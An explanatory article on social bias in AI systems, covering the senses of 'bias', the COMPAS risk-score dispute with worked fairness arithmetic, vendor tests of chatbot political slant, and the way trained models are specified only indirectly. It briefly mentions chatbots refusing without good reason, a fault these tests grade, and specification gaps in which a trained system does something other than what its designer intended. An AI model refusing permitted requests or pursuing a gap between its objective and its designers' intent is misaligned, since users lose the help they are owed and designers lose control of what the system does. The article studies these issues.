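# Social bias in AI systems: what the word means, why it arises without intent, and what is done to prevent it

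## What do people mean when they call an AI system biased?

Most people who call an artificial intelligence (AI) system biased mean that it shows social bias, which is behaviour that people judge unfair or harmful to some group by the standards of a society or its law. Examples include a hiring tool that marks down women's applications, face-recognition software that fails more often on darker faces, and a chatbot that repeats an ethnic stereotype.

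Statisticians and engineers used the word "bias" long before people applied it to unfair AI systems, and they used it for things with no necessary connection to fairness. To a statistician, bias is a systematic error in an estimate. In machine learning, it can also mean an assumption that a system needs in order to learn. People often confuse these senses, even in research papers. As a result, a team may correct an error that hurt nobody, or certify a system as "unbiased" when it treats people badly.

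Few designers set out to build an unfair system. Unfairness usually results from ordinary decisions about which data to use and what to predict.

### The parts of a learning system

Most of the systems at issue learn from examples. The designer, meaning whoever builds or trains the system, collects past cases and runs a procedure that finds a rule to fit them, rather than writing out a rule for every case. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives the example of a bank that wants recommendations on loan applications. For each past applicant, the bank has a record of income, property, family status, credit history, gender and criminal record, which engineers call features. It also has the outcome for the system to predict, approved or refused, which engineers write as 1 or 0 and call the target or the label. Features and targets together make up the training data.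 The resulting rule is the model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights.

Training also needs an objective, a quantity that the procedure makes as large or as small as it can. A common choice is to take the model's output for each past applicant, subtract the recorded outcome, square the difference and add up the squares. If the model gives 0.8 to someone the bank approved, that adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total. If the bank refused that person, it adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The procedure adjusts the weights until the total stops falling. Anything the bank cares about but leaves out of both the records and the total does not affect the weights.

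Chatbots have the same parts on a larger scale. The model is a language model, its training data are enormous quantities of text, its target at each step is the next word in that text, and its objective is to give that word as high a probability as possible. Companies then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to shape how it responds.

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or custom forbids unequal treatment. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) also includes age and marital status. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something else. A postcode can be a proxy for race where people of different races live in different districts, and arrest records are a proxy for crime, most of which officials never see. The bank is the deployer because it puts the system to use and controls how its staff run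 it. It may also be the designer.

### Bias in statistics

Statistical bias is the gap between the average value of an estimate and the true value of the thing it estimates:

bias = E(estimate) − true value

Here E, the expectation, is the average over a very long run of estimates. Suppose a room is at exactly 20 degrees and a thermometer reads 20.8, 21.1, 21.3, 20.9 and 20.9. The average is 21, so if the pattern continues, its bias is +1. A second thermometer in the same room reads 17, 23, 19, 21 and 20. Its average is 20, so if that pattern continues, it has no bias. For a single reading, the biased thermometer is still the better choice, because it is off by 1 degree on average and the other is off by 1.6. Subtracting 1 degree from each reading also removes its bias.

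Technical writers use the word "biased" without implying blame. They call a coin biased if it lands on heads 60 per cent of the time, for example. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) points out that statisticians sometimes prefer a biased estimator to an unbiased one.

Bias has another technical meaning in neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and then adds a constant, called the bias, that shifts the point at which the unit responds. Training adjusts a network's biases in this sense, which has nothing to do with prejudice. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) traces the usage to ADALINE, an early network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960.

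### The bias that learning needs

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that makes a learning method choose one pattern over others that fit the data equally well. For example, input 1 might give 2, input 2 give 4, and input 3 give 6. The rule "double x" fits these observations perfectly, but so does "double x, then add (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)", because the added part is zero at all three inputs. For input 4, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 14. Other rules that fit the data could give any answer, so the data alone can't determine which is right. Nearly everybody answers 8 because they prefer simple rules.

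The same difficulty arises when the cases are people. Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes eight kinds of applicant, and has past decisions on five of those kinds. A rule could approve or refuse each of the three unseen kinds, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules agree with every past decision. For any one unseen kind, four of these rules approve and four refuse. Without some preference among the rules, the lender has no basis for deciding about an unseen kind, however many records it holds on the other five.

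Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, named this need in a 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins later widened Mitchell's definition to include any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner considers or selects. Designers choose such assumptions on purpose. For instance, they may restrict a spam filter to rules that add up weighted word counts.

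A strong assumption helps when it is right and does harm when it is wrong. The appendix to *How to Shift Bias* calculates how much for a learner that guesses a series of yes-or-no answers, with a built-in lean towards one answer whose strength s runs from 0 to 1. When the lean does not decide the guess, the data do, with a small probability p of error. The statistical bias of the guess has size (1 − s)p if the lean is correct and (1 − s)p + s if it is mistaken. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.5, that is 0.05 for a correct lean and 0.55 for a mistaken one, compared with 0.1 for no lean. Inductive bias can therefore reduce statistical bias, and "removing bias" without saying which kind could make a system less accurate.

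### How social bias comes apart from the rest

Social bias, in the sense given at the start, is a judgement about behaviour, and statistical accuracy does not settle it. The thermometer that reads one degree high has a statistical bias but harms nobody. Now suppose a firm's managers used to invite 60 of every 100 qualified men to interview and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women. A model trained to predict the managers' invitations gives qualified men a probability of 0.6 and qualified women 0.3, so its average error against that target is zero for both sexes. If the firm uses those scores to choose whom to interview, it continues the old discrimination.

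*Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) argues that an algorithm can reinforce injustices by reproducing them accurately. An American health-care algorithm did something close to this when it predicted how much patients' care would cost instead of how ill they were.

*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) says that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, though not the other way round. Whether that holds depends on what counts as the true value. If the firm wanted to know who would do the job well, and 60 of every 100 people in each group would, then the estimate of 0.3 for women has a bias of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. But Emory and Grossman describe statistical bias as a difference between a system's outputs and real-world data. The real-world data here are the managers' decisions, which the model matches exactly, so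 by that description it has no statistical bias. The firm may have no record of how the women it never interviewed would have performed. In other cases, no better target would remove the objection. For example, younger defendants do reoffend more often, but judges are still reluctant to give them longer sentences for it.

Unequal treatment is not always social bias. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, imagine a model that gives older adults priority for flu shots. Age is a trait that the law often protects, but few would object, because older people are at greater risk. Emory and Grossman make a similar point with a loaded die. A gambler who slips it into a game cheats the other players, but students whose teacher has offered better marks for rolling sixes by any means may load an identical die without wronging anyone. The die has the same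 tendency in both cases, so whether using it is wrong depends on what people are using it for and what the others have agreed to.

### How the social sense entered computing

The word "bias" was originally neutral. Ghosh and Wilson trace it to the Old French *biais*, meaning a slant, a term used for cutting cloth diagonally. It entered English through the game of bowls, whose balls are weighted on one side so that they curve, and Shakespeare used it in that sense. In the twentieth century, the statistician Ronald Fisher applied it to the deviation of an estimate from the true value. Terms such as "sampling bias" and "researcher bias" followed, along with the idea that bias should be eliminated.

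The moral sense reached computing in 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an analysis of bias in computer systems that researchers still cite. They defined a system as biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminated against some people in favour of others. Under this definition, a program that makes the same mistake every time, with no unfair result, is faulty but not biased. Unfairly rejecting one deserving applicant because of a random error is not bias either, since there is no pattern.

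Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted cases of bias by origin into three kinds, none of which requires anyone to intend harm. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and institutions that existed before the system. Technical bias comes from the design, as when a voting machine displays the ballot above the eye level of short voters. Emergent bias appears only in use. For example, educational software that rewards competitive play may suit the pupils it was designed for but disadvantage pupils from a culture that values cooperation.

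For twenty years the subject was mostly an academic concern. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, writes that it reached the mainstream in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that software used in American courts to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. Studies of commercial face recognition and reports that an Amazon recruitment tool penalised women followed in 2018.

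In December 2017, Kate Crawford of Microsoft discussed the social sense of "bias" in a keynote at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference. The abstract of the talk, *The Trouble with Bias*, named several possible causes of unfair results, including the training data, the model, the goals of the system and poorer performance for some populations. Gizmodo reported that Crawford told the audience that "bias" already had a mathematical definition in their field, usually to do with errors of estimation or sampling. In 2020, Hellström and colleagues observed that news stories used the word in a sense that, at least on the surface, had nothing in common with its established technical one. Official bodies had adopted this usage by 2022, when both the American standards institute NIST and the International Organization for Standardization published documents on bias in AI.

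### What researchers mean by it

Specialists can also be imprecise about bias. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers about bias in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The review excluded papers on inductive bias and other technical senses of the word, so all 146 were supposed to concern social bias. Yet 16 per cent gave only a vague reason for the work or none, and 32 per cent had no apparent ethical motive and often focused instead on how well the system performed.

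Researchers also used the label "racial bias" for quite different things. Some word representations place African-American names nearer to unpleasant words, some software assigns a different strength of emotion to a sentence when the name in it changes, and some filters rate posts in African-American English as more offensive. The filters hurt people who write posts, while the word representations concern how text depicts people, and a remedy for one would not obviously help with the other.

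Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers using a distinction that has since become standard. Allocational harms arise when a system unfairly hands out resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. Representational harms arise when it demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise that the group exists. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

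The 2020 survey became famous, and its main advice, to state what behaviour is harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, was easy enough to follow. Five years later, Ghosh and Wilson checked whether researchers had followed it. Of 189 papers from the previous decade on AI systems and human identity, 155 (82 per cent) gave no working definition of bias. Among the papers published after the survey, only three defined the term with explicit reference to its advice.

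Of the 155 papers without a definition, 61 only gave examples of biased output. The other 94 used a formula, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of retrieved images, which Ghosh and Wilson do not accept as a definition. If formulas counted, about a third of the 189 papers would have no definition. The stricter count is more useful for social bias, because a formula specifies how to compute a score but does not explain why a high score is bad, or for whom. The score was usually about gender, which 151 papers dealt with, and 138 of those recognised only two genders.

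In the widest survey so far, *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to group 6,520 articles on AI that mention bias into 18 topics, based on the words the articles share. In some topics, researchers treat bias as discrimination. In others, it is something researchers add deliberately to get better results. For example, designers of search algorithms bias the search towards promising regions, and computer vision researchers build in the human habit of looking at the centre of a picture. Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a shared understanding of bias and should build one.

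Part of that spread, however, exists only because "bias" has unrelated meanings. The most typical article in one of the 18 topics is about "bias field correction", which evens out the brightness of MRI scans and has nothing to do with discrimination. The real problem arises when people confuse one meaning with another. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of "model bias", which may refer to a bias that shows up in a model or to one that the model itself causes. It also describes four papers that claimed to deal with "dataset bias", two of which addressed one kind of problem and two another, so an engineer who picks a method by its label could easily pick the wrong one.

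### Does the loose usage do harm?

Lindloff and Siegert think that the word "bias" has become a hindrance. They imagine a model that designs a school curriculum from data on every child in the world and treats all children alike. By the usual checks, it has no bias. It would still fail a disabled child or one who does not speak, because it sets a single standard for everyone. Lindloff and Siegert define discrimination as drawing distinctions along irrelevant lines. They argue that this is what people mean here by "bias", and that fairness sometimes requires treating people differently.

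Ghosh and Wilson worry that researchers who take "bias" to be bad by definition will aim for a system with no leanings, which cannot exist because every stage of design involves somebody's choices. Birhane reports a more political objection, that the phrase "algorithmic bias" is so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental technical fault for which nobody is responsible. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether algorithms themselves can be biased, describes the resulting quarrels between AI researchers and scholars of society as rather acrimonious, with both sides talking past each other.

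The argument for keeping the word is that it names a real kind of harm, which tests of accuracy can miss entirely, as they would with the hiring model. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), people who spoke of "gender bias" in the algorithm of Austria's public employment service meant that it amplified discrimination women already faced, not just that it made a statistical error. On this view, "bias" is a shorthand for structural inequality that can be useful to policymakers. Ghosh and Wilson ask researchers to be precise, but do not mind if ordinary users take "bias" to mean something bad.

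"Discrimination" would be an imperfect replacement too. It fits the loan and the job interview well, but a chatbot that describes an ethnic group in demeaning terms has not refused anyone anything, and the word also has its own legal tests. The critics have a stronger case about research papers, where a vague label can lead an engineer to the wrong remedy and a few more words would prevent it. An engineer can do little with "the model is biased" but would know what to look for after reading "the model gives women half the chance of an interview that it gives equally qualified men." People could still argue about whether the difference is unfair.

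## Who decides that a difference in treatment is a problem?

Calling a system socially biased means comparing what it does with what it ought to do. Two people can see the same figures and disagree about whether a system is biased because they hold it to different standards. The standard may come from a law, a company, a news organisation or a government, and people who call a system biased often don't say which standard they mean.

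### What a biased system departs from

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as any deviation from a standard, whether statistical, moral, legal or other, so the same thing can meet one standard and fail another. A self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh's roads may have no statistical bias as a model of Pittsburgh traffic but a large one as a model of American traffic, so whether it counts as biased depends on where its makers intend it to drive. Danks and London also cite American figures showing that women make up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but you would need to know how each came about to judge whether it departs from a moral standard. Danks and London conclude that merely calling an algorithm biased is uninformative until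 somebody names the standard.

The definition of bias as deviation from a standard is too broad. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) points out that every crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and that an athlete who fails a team's trial deviates from its standard of performance. But people wouldn't call a crime or a failed trial biased.

Kelly's philosophical book *Bias* (2022) gives a narrower account, in which the departure from a norm has to be systematic and, in the sense of "bias" that carries blame, the norm has to be genuine. This excludes random mistakes. But Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) gives the example of always pronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle", which is a systematic departure from a norm and not a bias of any kind. Kelly is aware of such cases and answers that the account aims to capture the important idea behind the word, and may differ from everyday usage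 at the margins.

Kelly adds that typical biases break a symmetry by failing to treat like cases alike in some respect that matters. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker when a defender steps sideways into the attacker's path, although the defender committed the foul. The referee makes the same mistake for both teams. On Kelly's general account, this referee is biased because the calls depart systematically from the rules, but the reviewer thinks the referee is merely incompetent. The symmetry test is useful here because neither team gains from the mistake, which supports the reviewer's view.

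Treating like cases differently can be harmless. In the old philosophical puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two identical bales of hay and starves if it can't treat them differently. A donkey that always takes the left-hand bale breaks the symmetry systematically and harms nobody. Kelly therefore keeps a neutral sense of "bias" alongside the one that carries blame. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) argues against positing the neutral sense at all.

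*AI biases as asymmetries* uses "bias" in the neutral sense throughout, defining it as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Whether a bias is objectionable is a separate question, decided on three grounds: error, unfair treatment and a flawed process. Suppose a food charity has promised to rank applications by severity of need and then by distance, but its staff put those from certain districts last whatever the need. The charity has broken its own process and treated people in those districts unfairly. A model of shoppers' tastes that learned from too few women, by contrast, makes errors about women and serves them worse than men. Identifying the grounds helps in choosing a remedy, because more data about women would improve the shopping model but would not fix the charity's ranking.

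*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophical paper on what people demand when they call an algorithm biased, describes a harder case for this account. A bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The difference disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority are worse off on all of these because of discrimination at school, at work and in housing. The algorithm predicts repayment accurately, so there is no error, and suppose it also follows the bank's process exactly. The only remaining ground is unfair treatment. To apply it, we have to ask whether the bias is unacceptably unfair, which is what the two sides were arguing about. *AI biases as asymmetries* acknowledges that its three grounds show what kind of evidence and argument to look for but do not decide the case.

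Johnson notes that Kelly's account explains why such arguments last. People check their own conduct and other people's against the norms they accept, and find that only their own complies.

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

How hard it is to find a standard depends partly on whether the harm is one of allocation or of representation, a distinction that *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) takes from Kate Crawford. In the paper's example of allocation, a woman receives a lower credit limit than her husband although they share a financial history. His limit is the standard, and anybody can calculate the gap.

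Representational harm can come from small habits, such as writing "athlete" for a man and "female athlete" for a woman, which treats men as the normal case. The harm builds up over years and across many people, so it is difficult to measure, and Crawford argues that most technical work on fairness has dealt with allocation instead. One output can do both kinds of harm. If a chatbot writes a weaker reference letter for a woman than for an equally good man, it portrays her as less able, and she may also lose the job.

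*AI biases as asymmetries* handles both kinds together, by treating attention and portrayal as resources that a system can distribute unfairly. This works for image searches that rarely show women, but it works badly for insults. A chatbot that demeaned every ethnic group equally would treat them all the same, yet few people would accept it. For representation, the standard has to include some idea of how people deserve to be portrayed, as well as a comparison between groups.

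### One risk score and two standards

Differences in allocation can be hard to judge even though there are numbers to compare. In the best-known dispute in the field, which was about allocation, both sides had their numbers roughly right.

COMPAS, the courtroom software that ProPublica reported on in 2016, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire and not on the defendant's race. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica obtained the county's scores and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 per cent) were flagged, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent).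 Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had low scores, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded with a different figure. It found that 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants reoffended, so a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Statisticians call this predictive parity. It is closely related to calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same average outcome in every group. A published rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

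Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica criticised.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tested COMPAS against both ProPublica's standard, which was how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, and Northpointe's, which was how many of the flagged people went on to reoffend. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity except at the lowest cutoffs, but its error rates differed between Black and white defendants across the whole range of cutoffs. Critics had objected that ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but raising it did not remove the gap.

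Both answers can be right, as a made-up example shows. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in A and 300 in B will reoffend. A system flags 500 people in group A and 300 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People who don't | 500 | 700 |
| People with a flag | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 (60% of flags) | 180 (60% of flags) |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
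| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

The system meets Northpointe's standard of fairness because 60 per cent of flags are correct in each group, but it fails ProPublica's because people in group A who will never reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as people in group B who will never reoffend.

The gap doesn't come from a hidden prejudice in the system. Chouldechova gives the formula that connects the quantities. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, r the share of flags that are right, and m the share of reoffenders whom the system misses. Then:

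share of non-reoffenders with a flag = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m)

In the example, r is 0.6 in both groups. So is 1 − m, since the system catches 300 of 500 reoffenders in group A and 180 of 300 in group B. The formula gives 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. The results differ only because p does. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the system sometimes flags people wrongly, it can't have the same r, the same m and the same rate of wrong flags in both.

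Any repair of this gap creates another. To cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged in group A from 40 per cent to 17, while keeping 60 per cent of flags correct, the system could flag only about 214 people in that group. It would then catch about 129 of the group's 500 reoffenders, or 26 per cent, against 60 per cent in group B. Alternatively, the designer could make the system worse for group B, so that it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of non-reoffenders there too. It would then flag 280 non-reoffenders along with the 180 reoffenders, and only 39 per cent of flags in group B would be correct.

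Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about three conditions for scores that express a probability. The scores must be calibrated within each group, people who turn out to reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the system predicts every case perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

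In a group where a share p of people reoffend, let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration means that the scores in the group add up to the number of its reoffenders, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, or (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x). For a group with p = 0.5 this gives y = 1 − x, and for a group with p = 0.3 it gives y = 3/7 × (1 − x). If x and y must be the same in both groups, both equations hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means the system is never wrong. If the groups have the same reoffending rate, giving everyone a score of p also meets these conditions, but it is useless.

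Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies equally to a judge who estimates risks from experience.

It also leaves open which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Chouldechova shows that the effect on each group depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag added ten months to a sentence, the average non-reoffender in group A in the example above would serve 2.3 months longer than the average non-reoffender in group B, because 40 per cent of non-reoffenders in group A are flagged, compared with 17 per cent in group B. If a flag instead brought help in finding a job, non-reoffenders in group A would have the advantage.

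Philosophers have defended both sides. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, Brian Hedden thinks that fairness requires a score to mean the same thing for every group, which favours Northpointe. Lily Hu replies that each person belongs to many groups at once, and no imperfect score is calibrated for all of them. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King compare the ratio of wrong flags to missed reoffenders across groups, as a sign of whether the people using the system care equally about each group. In the made-up example that ratio is one to one in both groups, so the system passes their test. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS it is about 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants, so COMPAS fails. Treating like cases alike doesn't settle the matter, because ProPublica counts people who will behave the same way as like cases, while Northpointe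 counts people with the same score.

Some writers doubt that any of these formulas captures fairness. Ben Green and Lily Hu say that the theorem shows a conflict between statistics, and that calling it an impossibility of fairness confuses measures of fairness with fairness itself. Edenberg and Wood ask why the rates differ, and point to heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, which leads to more arrests. On that view, both Northpointe and ProPublica measured COMPAS against a record that was already unfair.

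### Political bias

Since 2025 the American government has also used "bias" to mean a political slant in chatbots. In July of that year President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and describes "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts a model's answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders, in the images it generated. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies.

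Many researchers would call it bias if a model's pictures of doctors showed only white men, and would see an instruction to vary them as a correction. Under the order, that correction may itself count as bias. The pictures of the founders were wrong because they contradicted the historical record. There is no such record for an imaginary doctor, so someone has to choose whether the standard is the profession as it is or as it might be.

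AI companies have developed their own standards. OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from various political angles, some neutral and some heavily loaded. Another model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed any sign of bias.

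Anthropic published a different test the following month. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as an argument for the Democratic approach to health care and one for the Republican approach. A model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful. On this measure Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed 95 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

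Both tests rely on symmetry, though not to the same extent. A chatbot that flattered conservatives and liberals equally could do well on Anthropic's main measure but would lose points on OpenAI's test for inflaming users' views. Symmetry is also a doubtful standard where the evidence favours one side, because making an equally strong case for each may mislead the reader. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and in both tests that is the company that makes the model, which also chooses the grader.

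### Does the accusation smuggle in a theory of justice?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased in a regulation, a guideline or a protest is a demand that somebody change it, and that nobody may make such a demand of others who could reasonably reject it. The usual definitions of algorithmic bias assume that inequality is wrong in itself, which is a contested view. The paper describes a hypothetical algorithm that checks diabetic patients for serious eye disease. Trained human graders catch 90 per cent of cases, while the algorithm catches 97 per cent among members of one ethnic group and 100 per cent among everybody else. All patients are better off, but there is now a gap between the two groups.

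A strict egalitarian would forbid the algorithm. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might accept it, since the worst off gain too, and someone who thinks justice only requires a decent minimum might see nothing wrong with catching 97 per cent of cases. The paper concludes that officials and campaigners should not call the algorithm biased, because these views are all reasonable. If it caught only 89 per cent of cases in the first group, which is below the existing standard of care, it would be objectionable on all of these views, and calling it biased would be legitimate.

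The eye-disease case is persuasive, since it's odd to use the same word for an unequal improvement and for a refusal to interview women. The general rule is harder to accept. It says that the least demanding theory applies wherever reasonable people disagree, which is itself a contested view about justice and suits whoever benefits from the present arrangement. The paper does limit the rule. It counts disagreement as reasonable only if the disagreement would survive flawless reasoning from equally good evidence, and it exempts seminar discussions and a chief executive who decides that the company's own algorithm is too biased to use.

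Edenberg and Wood draw nearly the opposite lesson from disagreement. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that people who differ about theories of justice can still agree that racial discrimination is wrong, and they warn that companies may use the unfinished debate as an excuse to do nothing about clear cases. They also reject Danks and London's neutral definition, because if every deviation is a bias, no system can be free of bias, and a company can dismiss a call for unbiased algorithms as a call for "round squares". They prefer to speak of justice and equity, but admit that this will bring its own arguments over what to make equal and how to express it in mathematics.

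Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality* that calling something "biased" always implies a standard it is biased relative to. In a lending decision, a law or a benchmark can supply that standard. When somebody asks a chatbot for a story or an opinion, nothing does, so they think it more useful to ask what position the language model's answer comes from. They call this position positionality, and it builds up in layers from the training text, the later tuning, the company's instructions, the application and the conversation itself. They think no model can be without a position, although vendors present theirs as even-handed instruments that have none.

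The idea suits political slant and portrayal, where two companies can each call their model neutral and mean different things. It would be less useful to an applicant whom the bank has turned down, because the applicant needs to know how the bank treated similar people of another race or sex. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that "bias" is still a useful term for such decisions.

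## What does it mean to specify a system indirectly?

To specify a system indirectly is to fix its behaviour without writing that behaviour down. A bank does this when it trains a lending model. Its staff choose past cases, an outcome to predict, a way to score the predictions and a type of model, and a training procedure turns those choices into thousands or billions of weights. The bank could instead write its policy as an ordinary program that approves anyone whose income is at least three times the yearly repayments and who has missed no payment in two years. If an employee added "and who does not live in the northern districts" to that program, an auditor could read the clause and ask who put it there, but a trained model contains no such clause to find.

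Hand-written programs can discriminate too. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) recounts how two senior lecturers at St George's Hospital Medical School in London reported the school's admissions software to a public commission in 1986. The program, which chose applicants for interview, was unfair to women and people with non-European names. A member of staff had written it to save work, and the school hoped it would also make selection more consistent. A minister told the UK Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were true and revised its procedures. An investigator can at least check a program like this rule by rule.

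Engineers normally check software against a written description of what it should do in each situation. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the American navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that a trained system has no such description. Its specification is whatever follows from the data set and the training objective, so it is unclear what an engineer should check the system against. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar point about software safety methods, which assume that people programmed the control structure explicitly.

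Designers specify systems indirectly because they often can't write the rules. Almost anybody can recognise a cat in a photograph, but nobody can list the rules they use to do it. A bank could write lending rules, but it may use a model instead, hoping it will find patterns its staff would miss.

### What each choice leaves undecided

The data the bank's staff start with determine which patterns can be found. The data don't show which of those patterns the bank would be willing to defend in public, or how to treat kinds of applicants who rarely applied before.

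The bank next chooses the target, which is what the system learns to predict. It might choose whether a borrower repaid or whether its loan officers approved the application, and the resulting systems could treat people quite differently. A badly chosen target can make even an accurate system unfair. Even a good target leaves everything besides the prediction unspecified, including whether a refused applicant gets a reason that makes sense.

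The objective then turns a set of predictions into a single number. Suppose it counts mistakes, and two models each make 10 mistakes on the same 50 men and 50 women, all of whom would repay a loan. The first model refuses five men and five women, and the second refuses ten women. Both get the same score because the objective doesn't measure how the mistakes are divided between men and women.

The model family is the type of rule that training can produce, such as a weighted sum of facts, a decision tree or a neural network. The choice of family rules out some behaviour. For example, a simple weighted sum has to count a two-year gap in employment equally against a parent who stayed at home and a worker who was fired. But choosing a weighted sum doesn't determine the weights, and many sets of weights may fit the records about equally well.

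The staff may never think about some remaining details, such as the initial weights and the order in which training goes through the records. Software usually sets these at random. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of equally good models, compares some of the developer's own design decisions to flipping a coin.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what you want, such as for a robot to move a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is the mathematical approximation of that wish that you give the robot, perhaps a penalty for slowness and another for going too near other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. The levels can also differ when no computer is involved. Managers who want staff to understand a subject may require a yearly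 training session, and staff may sit through it without listening.

### What the objective measures and what it ignores

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, express the goal of almost all machine learning in one line:

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), for θ in Θ

Here θ (theta) is one complete setting of the weights, which gives one possible rule for treating applicants. Θ is the set of settings the designer allows, and f is the objective, which gives each setting a score. "Arg max" picks out the setting or settings with the highest score, and the best setting is called θ*. For the bank, f could be the negative of the average squared error, so that smaller errors mean a higher score. Nobody can calculate f exactly, because it covers future applicants as well as past ones, so the training procedure estimates it from the records.

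A designer can build fairness into this formula by leaving unfair rules out of Θ or by subtracting a penalty for unfairness from f. Thomas and colleagues explain why both are hard with the example of a robot that must not injure people. Its designer can't limit Θ to safe neural networks, because nobody knows in advance which settings of the weights would lead to an injury. A penalty lowers the score of dangerous networks, but the procedure has limited data and may still return one.

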